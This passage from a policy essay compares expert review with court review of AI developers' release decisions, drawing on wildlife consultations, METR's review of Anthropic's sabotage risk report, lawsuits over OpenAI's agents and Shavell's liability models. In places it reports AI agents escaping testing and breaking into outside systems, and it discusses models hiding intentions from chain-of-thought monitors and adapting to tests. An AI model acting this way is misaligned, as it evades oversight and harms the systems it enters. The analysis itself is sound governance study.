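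One reading is that the duty has almost no effect. The Service found jeopardy more often in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Defenders of Wildlife (2016), the conservation charity where Malcom and Li worked. Species haven't obviously become safer since then, so the Service may have become more reluctant to object. An official who writes a jeopardy opinion can expect a fight with another part of the government, which approving the project would avoid.

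The other reading is that agencies change their projects before the final opinion. An agency that wants to build a road knows roughly what the wildlife experts will object to, so it can move the route away from a nesting site at the start or agree to do so during the consultation. The Service then writes its opinion on the revised route and correctly finds no jeopardy. Defenders of Wildlife adds that even in the earlier period 99.9% of projects eventually went ahead, with limited changes. On this reading, the two jeopardy findings are the cases where negotiation failed.

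The National Marine Fisheries Service, the other wildlife agency, finds jeopardy in about 0.3% of its consultations. That is about ten times the Fish and Wildlife Service's rate if only formal consultations are counted, and about 130 times if informal ones are included. Early changes to projects don't easily explain the gap, because agencies can make them whichever service they consult. Marine projects may, however, be more dangerous to wildlife. Researchers who compared over 120 consultations with the official handbook also found that the marine agency's work was better. Both services often failed to take account of harm they had already authorised, but the Fish and Wildlife Service's failures were more serious.

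This supports the view that the Fish and Wildlife Service applies the law weakly, but it doesn't mean that consultation is useless. The marine experts found that federal agencies often misjudged the effects of their own projects, and *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) concludes that the expert check matters. Both readings are probably partly right, with many projects improving early on and some harmful ones getting through.

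Malcom and Li used their data to challenge the claim that the law holds up development. A published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, objects that the data show nothing about economic effects. The objection has merit, because a builder who moves a road to avoid a jeopardy finding still pays for the move. It also applies to the benefits, since a count of final opinions can't show how many animals the new route saved.

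Researchers could settle much of this by comparing each project's first plan with what the agency finally built. An AI regulator should likewise record the first plan and final version of each release. If developers can discuss a release informally with the reviewers before submitting it, most of the improvement may happen before anyone writes an opinion, and a count of objections would miss it.

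### AI developers

For AI, the evidence consists only of individual cases, nearly all from voluntary reviews. One of the best documented is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR received an unredacted draft in August 2025 and spent about two months reviewing it.

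Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. Like many models, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people or other software can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. METR therefore sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Opus 4's training had involved no such penalties.

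Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mistake to internal miscommunication that became clear only because of METR's questions. It also says that working with METR sped up some changes in the company's practices.

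An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic probably resolved more than 11 of the original ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without putting them into words, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its tests and adapted to them.

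The review made the report more accurate, but the conclusion stayed the same. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and the models were already on the market, so the review could not affect the decision to release them. METR also had limited means of checking Anthropic's answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies to the checklist but could interview only one, and it couldn't verify some of the figures on computing power.

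A review can also change the reasons for a conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It also recommended that Anthropic improve its staff surveys, for instance by surveying more people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and raises no complaints about how the company presented the available evidence.

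OpenAI says it repaired its production safeguards after another review, the summer pilot by METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident just by preparing transcripts for METR. That preparation is the closest AI example of the extra care that seems to have prevented many of the caesareans.

None of these outside reviews stopped or delayed a model. This is weak evidence about what a referral procedure would do, because reviewers who arrive after a release have little chance to prevent it. OpenAI's board committee has delayed several models, but its members are the company's own directors.

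The published cases may also be unrepresentative. When METR reviewed four companies in early 2026, each could withdraw without an announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Many small corrections probably went unrecorded.

Developers release too few major models for a trial like the Latin American one, which needed almost 150,000 births and still produced a barely statistically significant result. A smaller experiment could at least test whether the prospect of review makes staff more careful. A regulator could randomly select half of a developer's minor updates, tell staff in advance that outsiders would review those, and ask independent graders to compare the safety cases for both halves without knowing which updates had been selected. If the safety cases were equally good, the prospect of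 review would probably be having little effect.

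## How a developer's decision can be brought before a court

Nobody has a general right to appeal against a company's safety decision, although the law usually allows the losing side in a court case to appeal and a company to challenge a government order. A court will examine an AI developer's decision to release a model only if the decision matters to an ordinary lawsuit.

A lawsuit over a developer's decision needs a claimant with standing (the legal right to bring that particular case), a legal duty that the developer may have broken, evidence, and a remedy that the court can order. Suppose a researcher had thought in September 2026 that OpenAI was about to restart its training too soon. A US federal court would have required the researcher to show a concrete injury, past or imminent, that OpenAI had caused and that a ruling could remedy. A small risk shared with everyone else would probably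 not have counted. No law plainly gave the public a right to a careful restart, and OpenAI still held the evidence.

The result also depends on the standard of review, meaning how closely the court examines the decision. Judges and juries decide for themselves whether a company took enough care to avoid hurting other people. Courts defer much more when shareholders challenge how directors run a business, or when a company challenges a government order on national security.

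### Enforcement by a state

A state's attorney general can avoid the problem of standing by suing on behalf of the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. A private claimant must have lost money or property to sue under the competition law, and must have suffered a special injury to sue over a public nuisance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, can bring both claims without meeting these requirements.

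The state alleges under the competition law that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission and misled people about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. This argument makes a developer's public promises close to a legal duty. That helps when no statute specifies how securely a developer must test its models, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

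The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so a judge would have to weigh the risks and benefits of OpenAI's experiments, much as expert reviewers would. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies, which makes it hard to predict whether the claim will succeed. California courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers.

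The state can also demand documents before it sues, which a private claimant usually can't. Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it briefed the office several times.

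The lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool, discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the two sides settle before trial, much of that account may stay private.

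California wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court used roughly that method when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

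No court has yet ruled on either claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That may be true, but it is a weak legal defence.

California also has a law written for frontier AI developers, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a safety framework, fails to report a critical incident, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A court would therefore ask whether the developer kept to its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.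 The enforcement clause provides for penalties but not for orders to change how a company works, which may be one reason Bonta used older laws.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI disputed a watchdog's claim that it had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The watchdog could publicise its complaint and send it to the attorney general, but it had no right to sue OpenAI under the law. Employees have a narrower right to sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

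New York's RAISE Act also relies on the state's attorney general, who from 1 January 2027 will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives private citizens no right to sue.

Both laws therefore depend on one elected official's willingness to take on an important local industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in California raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but a different attorney general might not have.

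### Damages for people who were harmed

Someone injured by a model can sue without waiting for a state to act. In the best-known chatbot case to reach an outcome, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, and Google had licensed its technology. Garcia argued that the product was defective and the companies negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companies had taken enough care.

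A damages claim can also challenge a release decision directly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a user whose mental state deteriorated while using GPT-4o. His lawyers allege that Altman personally overruled the company's safety team and compressed months of testing into one week to beat competitors. To decide whether that was negligent, a court would have to examine what OpenAI knew before the release and what longer testing might have found, the same questions that reviewers would have asked beforehand.

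Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. American courts often assess this with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that isolating a test network properly would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $16 million (0.8% of $2 billion), so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

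Courts rarely have such figures in real cases. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that judges and juries may assume that a developer was careless because an accident happened. The problem is worse with AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a model failed. An unexplained failure can also weaken the claimant's case, since the claimant normally has to prove both that the developer was careless and that this caused the injury. Htin proposes presuming negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

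The EU has adopted a milder version of this idea. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either of these excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the developer has to disprove it. Only individuals can claim, however, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

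All of these claims require an actual injury. A developer that takes a reckless risk and gets away with it owes nobody damages.

### Suits over a company's own governance

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for harming it. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the business judgment rule makes such suits difficult. Courts presume that a decision was proper if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, and don't ask whether it was wise. Directors who read a safety case, discussed it and approved a dangerous release would probably win, even if the model later caused a disaster.

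Directors have less protection if they paid no attention at all. Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. A claimant must show that the directors set up no monitoring system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied this test in a shareholder lawsuit over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, an aircraft that Boeing's own employees had helped to certify. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge held that these facts, if true, would amount to a breach of duty, and let the case continue. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle the case. The money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families,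 because the claim was for the company's losses.

This ruling gives AI companies' directors a strong reason to ask about safety but a weaker one to act on what they learn. OpenAI has a safety committee that, according to its chair, has delayed several models, so shareholders could hardly argue that the company has no system for overseeing safety. They might do better to argue that directors ignored the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, but they would first have to prove that the directors had received them. The Boeing shareholders built their case from internal documents obtained under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's records. Delaware narrowed that law in 2025, mostly to formal board papers, so staff messages about an escaped agent would now be harder to get.

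OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Those people can't sue to enforce this duty; only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion in March 2026, which would make a 2% stake worth about $17 billion. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

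Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's original nonprofit $38 million, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024 for allegedly "stealing a charity" by moving to a for-profit structure. Donors can't normally supervise a charity through the courts, because that is the attorney general's job. Musk's standing depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). California's attorney general declined to join, saying his office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*).

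Musk asked the court to award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for claims over a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jurors found that he had known enough to sue by 2021. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk said he would appeal.

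The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. But the trial produced hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, and the testimony about delayed models from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee. Even when a lawsuit fails, the public can learn things from it that the company would not have volunteered.

### Appeals by a developer against the government

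Developers also ask courts to overturn official decisions. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

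Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

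Anthropic had decent grounds for a legal challenge. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the Commerce Department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power.

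Anthropic negotiated with officials, but its customer Legion LegalTech went to court. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and employees in Canada whom the order cut off. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers. It had few other options, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. That statute lets a judge ask whether an agency considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, a test under which a letter without reasons would have been difficult to defend.

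No judge ruled on Legion's argument, so it remains unsettled whether the government can lawfully take a model offline in this way. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped its case within days, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). A developer that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate, even when it has a good case.

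Anthropic did sue over another order. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism and had not acted on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

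A few weeks later, in a related case, a divided federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). If officials describe an order about an AI model as a security measure, whether it survives in court may depend heavily on how willing the particular judges are to question that description.

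Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer has about two months to challenge a fine before the EU's General Court, and a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the fine. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU's courts unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase one. But they generally overturn the Commission's technical judgements, such as whether a model poses a systemic risk, only when they find a clear error.

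The right to appeal favours developers that want to go ahead with a release. A company can challenge an order that stops a release, but outsiders will rarely succeed in challenging a regulator's failure to issue one. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A regulator therefore runs less legal risk if it doesn't issue an order.

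### Acting before the harm

Most of these cases take far longer than a developer takes to make its next decision.

| Case | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Californian counties and cities against lead paint makers | 2000–2019 | Settlement for $305 million |
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | October 2024–January 2026 | Settlement |
| Shareholders against Boeing's directors | 2019–2022 | Settlement |
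| Musk against OpenAI | 2024–May 2026 | Dismissal because Musk sued too late |
| Legion against the US government | June–July 2026 | Withdrawal after the government lifted the order |
| Intel against a European competition fine | 2009–2024 | Annulment of the €1.06 billion fine |

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. A court could have influenced the restart only through an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction while a case is in progress, often within weeks, and a temporary restraining order within a day or so if the emergency is clear.

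To get a preliminary injunction from an American federal court, an applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship is in its favour, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money can't make up for later. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion tried to meet this requirement by arguing that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive.

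Early in his case, Musk applied for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025 because the existence of a charitable trust was a "toss-up", so Musk had not shown that he was likely to win (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She offered a faster trial instead. She also wrote that if a trust existed, the balance of hardship would favour Musk. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, takes this to mean that she would have granted the injunction to someone who clearly had standing. That reading is plausible, and the attorney general clearly had standing to bring such a case.

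The requirement of likely harm is a bigger obstacle for AI safety. In 2008, in a case about whether naval sonar would injure whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough. In the earlier example of a release worth $50 million with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected loss to society is four times the gain. But a 2% chance doesn't make the harm likely, so a judge who applied the test literally would let the release go ahead. The test works much better for harm that is already happening, such as a factory polluting a river, than for a model that will probably be harmless but might be catastrophic.

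A state can get an injunction more easily in its own courts. In California, if a public authority shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The court weighs the two harms only if the defendant shows that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The state also doesn't have to post the bond that a private applicant usually must, which covers the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Few private applicants could afford a bond large enough to cover the delayed launch of a frontier model.

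Even a state has to find out about the decision in time to challenge it. Developers rarely announce a restart or an internal deployment in advance, so an attorney general would probably need a warning from an employee, with enough detail to persuade a judge within a few days. If the developer was about to publish a model's weights, the court would have to issue its order before the upload.

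## Expert referral and court review compared, and how they can be combined

A lawsuit usually comes too late to stop a particular decision, but the threat of one can make a developer careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) examines how far society should rely on that threat. It compares liability after harm with regulation before it on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The same test applies to a referral procedure because it also works before the harm, though it is milder than most regulation, since the reviewers may only advise.

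### Shavell's four factors

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. This is an advantage when the firm knows more than the government about its risks and the cost of reducing them, because a poorly informed regulator will demand useless precautions and overlook good ones. An AI developer knows its own models and network better than any outsider, but it may know less about pathogens than a virologist. Reviewers with good access can combine the developer's knowledge with their own, so a referral procedure does better on this factor than a distant regulator would.

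Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability can also give developers a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose them. A test that finds a danger helps the developer's engineers, but it also helps the lawyer who later sues the company. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the best basis for suits over AI, but considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers look for risks and reduce them.

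The second factor is whether the firm could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $10 billion and could cause an accident costing $100 billion. The law makes the developer pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, but it can't pay more than its $10 billion. It can choose between three levels of containment for its models.

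| Containment | Cost | Chance of accident | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus the firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $30 million | 0.5% | $530 million | $80 million |
| Full | $130 million | 0.2% | $330 million | $150 million |

Full containment is best for society, but basic containment is cheapest for the firm, because 90% of the harm would fall on other people. The firm would choose full containment only if it had more than about $33 billion to lose.

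The third factor is whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know that a model contributed to their injury, or may be unable to prove it. If the firm in the example had a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected payments would halve, and no containment would be its least expensive option ($50 million, against $55 million for basic containment). Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages, but that achieves nothing if the original damages would already bankrupt the firm.

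When accidents are rare, liability costs less to run than expert review. Reviewers have to examine every referred decision, including the safe ones, while courts hear cases only when something goes wrong. If a developer referred 20 decisions a year and each review cost $2 million, the total would be $40 million a year. A $200 million lawsuit once every 20 years would average $10 million a year.

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct control. By the same reasoning, developers should seek expert review of the few decisions that could cause more harm than they could pay for, or harm that nobody could trace to them, and leave the rest to the courts.

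Legal scholars disagree about how much liability can do to reduce the risks of frontier AI. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil, the law professor who favours compulsory insurance, replied that the central problem is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost, which liability addresses directly. He is right about the problem, but liability addresses it only up to the amount a developer can pay.

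Some proposals would raise that limit. One, on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers share any liability that one of them couldn't pay, much as American insurers cover the claims of an insolvent rival. Another, described by LawAI, would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer has been running a much larger risk. If the firm in the example had a 10% chance of such a near miss and a 1% chance of the $100 billion accident, a court could charge it $10 billion for each near miss, which the firm could just about afford. The expected payment would then equal the expected harm of $1 billion. LawAI acknowledges that this fails if the disaster comes without a warning. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened.

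### Why the two work better together

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

The containment example shows how one can make up for the other. Suppose now that the firm pays only if it was negligent, and that a court would treat full containment as reasonable care. Full containment would free the firm from liability but cost it $130 million. Basic containment still costs it only $80 million, so the firm chooses basic. A regulator then sets a minimum standard. It doesn't know exactly what is needed, so it requires an intermediate level of containment that costs $110 million and leaves a 0.3% chance of an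 accident.

If the firm does only what the regulator requires, it pays $110 million plus an expected $30 million in damages, or $140 million in all. Full containment is now cheaper, at $130 million. Neither the regulator's standard nor the threat of a lawsuit was strong enough alone, but together they lead the firm to the right choice. Reviewers of an AI developer could have a similar effect without identifying the ideal safeguard, as long as they prevented the serious lapses that make carelessness profitable.

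The two designs also differ in ways that Shavell's test doesn't cover.

| | Expert referral | Court review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Usually after harm, or earlier through an injunction |
| Who can start it | The developer, when a trigger applies; in some designs the reviewers or a regulator | A claimant with standing, or an attorney general |
| Expertise | Specialists in the risk | A generalist judge, sometimes with a jury, who hears experts hired by each side |
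| Publicity | Often confidential, with a published summary | Mostly public, unless the parties settle |
| Precedent | None, unless the reviewers publish their opinions and follow them | Appeal rulings bind lower courts |
| Remedy | Advice, conditions or a veto | Damages, penalties or an order |
| Delay | Days to months for every referred decision | Months to years, but only for disputed decisions |
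| Typical error | Missing what the developer also missed | Deferring to a bad decision, or condemning a reasonable one because it ended badly |

Precedent is an underrated advantage of courts. If an appeal court held that a developer was negligent to leave a serious alert unanswered for hours, every other developer would have a reason to employ enough staff to answer alerts promptly. If expert reviewers told one company the same thing in confidence, only that company would learn from it.

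### Whether judges can correct experts

One argument for involving judges is that they are not experts. Vermeule quotes the law professor John Applegate, who called a second opinion from non-experts a hedge against the "tunnel vision" of an expert agency. On this view, judges have a broader outlook than specialists, who are competent but narrow. For example, a panel of network engineers reviewing OpenAI's September escape might concentrate on the gap in the DNS filtering. A judge who knew nothing about DNS might ask why nobody stopped the run sooner, which was at least as important.

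One objection to court review is that judges can't assess the science. Two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about how to handle this problem in a 1976 case about lead in petrol. David Bazelon thought technically illiterate judges were dangerously unreliable when they reviewed scientific evidence, and wanted them to check the agency's procedures instead. Harold Leventhal answered that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. LawAI reports a similar worry about AI from Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, who thinks judges lack the expertise to enforce liability consistently.

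Each side in a lawsuit can hire experts to explain the evidence, but the judge then has to choose between confident specialists paid by opposing sides. An opinion that independent reviewers wrote before the dispute began would be more useful, because the judge could check whether the developer's reasons answered the reviewers' objections. American courts have done roughly this for decades in disputes over air pollution.

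### American air pollution standards

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants and must review them at least every five years. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee recommends changes. The EPA's head appoints the members and may reject their advice, but the agency must explain any important difference between its proposal and the committee's recommendations. States, companies and campaigners can then challenge the final rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

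The D.C. Circuit's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) concerned fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel and can damage the heart and lungs. The committee wanted the EPA to cut the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to between 12 and 14, but in 2006 the EPA kept it at 15. The judges promised an "extreme degree of deference" to the agency on scientific data within its expertise. They still sent the limit back, because the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 would protect the public with a margin of safety, given the evidence about short bursts of pollution and about illness from long exposure.

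The court said that the agency's reasons didn't support a limit of 15, but it didn't say that 15 was too high. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) points out that the views of advisers and career staff carried a lot of weight in the case, even though the agency's political leaders had overridden them. In December 2012 the EPA lowered the limit to 12.

The advice counted for less in the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The committee had recommended an ozone limit of 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million, and the EPA chose 0.075. Mississippi and several industry groups called this too strict, while other states and environmental groups called it too lax. The judges said they do not look at such a decision "as would a scientist" and upheld the health limit. They sent back a separate limit meant to protect plants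 and other things besides health. Oren's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* concludes that an agency can disagree with its advisers but has to give a rational explanation.

The court upheld the health limit largely because the committee had not made clear what kind of advice it was giving. According to a passage of the ruling quoted on JD Supra, the EPA could not have ignored a scientific finding that ozone was likely to cause harm at 0.070. But the judges couldn't tell whether the committee had made such a finding or had only judged how much protection the public should have. The second is a policy judgment, and courts defer to the agency on those. Lazarus (2013) describes this distinction as decisive for the court.

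Reviewers of AI developers could avoid the same problem by separating findings from recommendations in their opinions. If they mix the two, a developer can dismiss a finding as a matter of opinion. "This model gives a beginner useful help in making a pathogen" is a finding, and a developer that rejects it needs contrary evidence. "The company should wait three months" is a recommendation, which is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

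These cases also show how slow court review can be. The court took more than two years to send the particle limit back to the EPA, which needed almost four more to replace it, and the old limit applied the whole time. The ozone ruling came over five years after the rule, partly because the EPA had asked the court to wait while it reconsidered. The court also cannot choose the new limit itself, so an agency may set the same limit again with better reasons.

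An administration can dismiss the committee's members more easily than it can end the committee's legal role. In January 2025, about a week after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed all of them, as the Biden administration had done in 2021. The law still requires the committee's review before the EPA revises a limit, but the head of the agency chooses the members. An agency can also try to get a limit removed in court, which doesn't require the committee's review. In November 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the stricter particle limit it had adopted in 2024.

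### Detained patients in England

English mental health law divides the work differently, giving one question to a doctor beforehand and another to a tribunal afterwards. A hospital can detain some people with a mental disorder and treat them without their consent. To continue medication after three months, it needs either the patient's consent or the approval of a second opinion appointed doctor, whom the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, assigns to the case. (The Mental Health Act 2025 shortens the three months to two, but the government is phasing in its reforms over several years.) Electroconvulsive therapy needs the same doctor's approval if patients can't make the decision themselves.

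The doctor examines the patient, consults two other people involved in the patient's care and decides whether the treatment is appropriate. The doctor can veto the treatment, although the hospital may give certain urgent treatment without waiting for the decision. The courts control how the doctor uses this power. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that the doctor must normally give the patient written reasons for approving treatment that the patient has refused, a duty that judges can enforce without knowing which drug is best.

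A patient who wants to leave hospital goes to a tribunal instead. A judge, a doctor and a third member with experience of mental health care hear the case, and they must release the patient unless satisfied that the legal grounds for detention still exist. They cannot change the medication. Having a doctor on the panel lets the tribunal question the hospital's evidence directly, which partly answers the complaint that judges can't follow the science.

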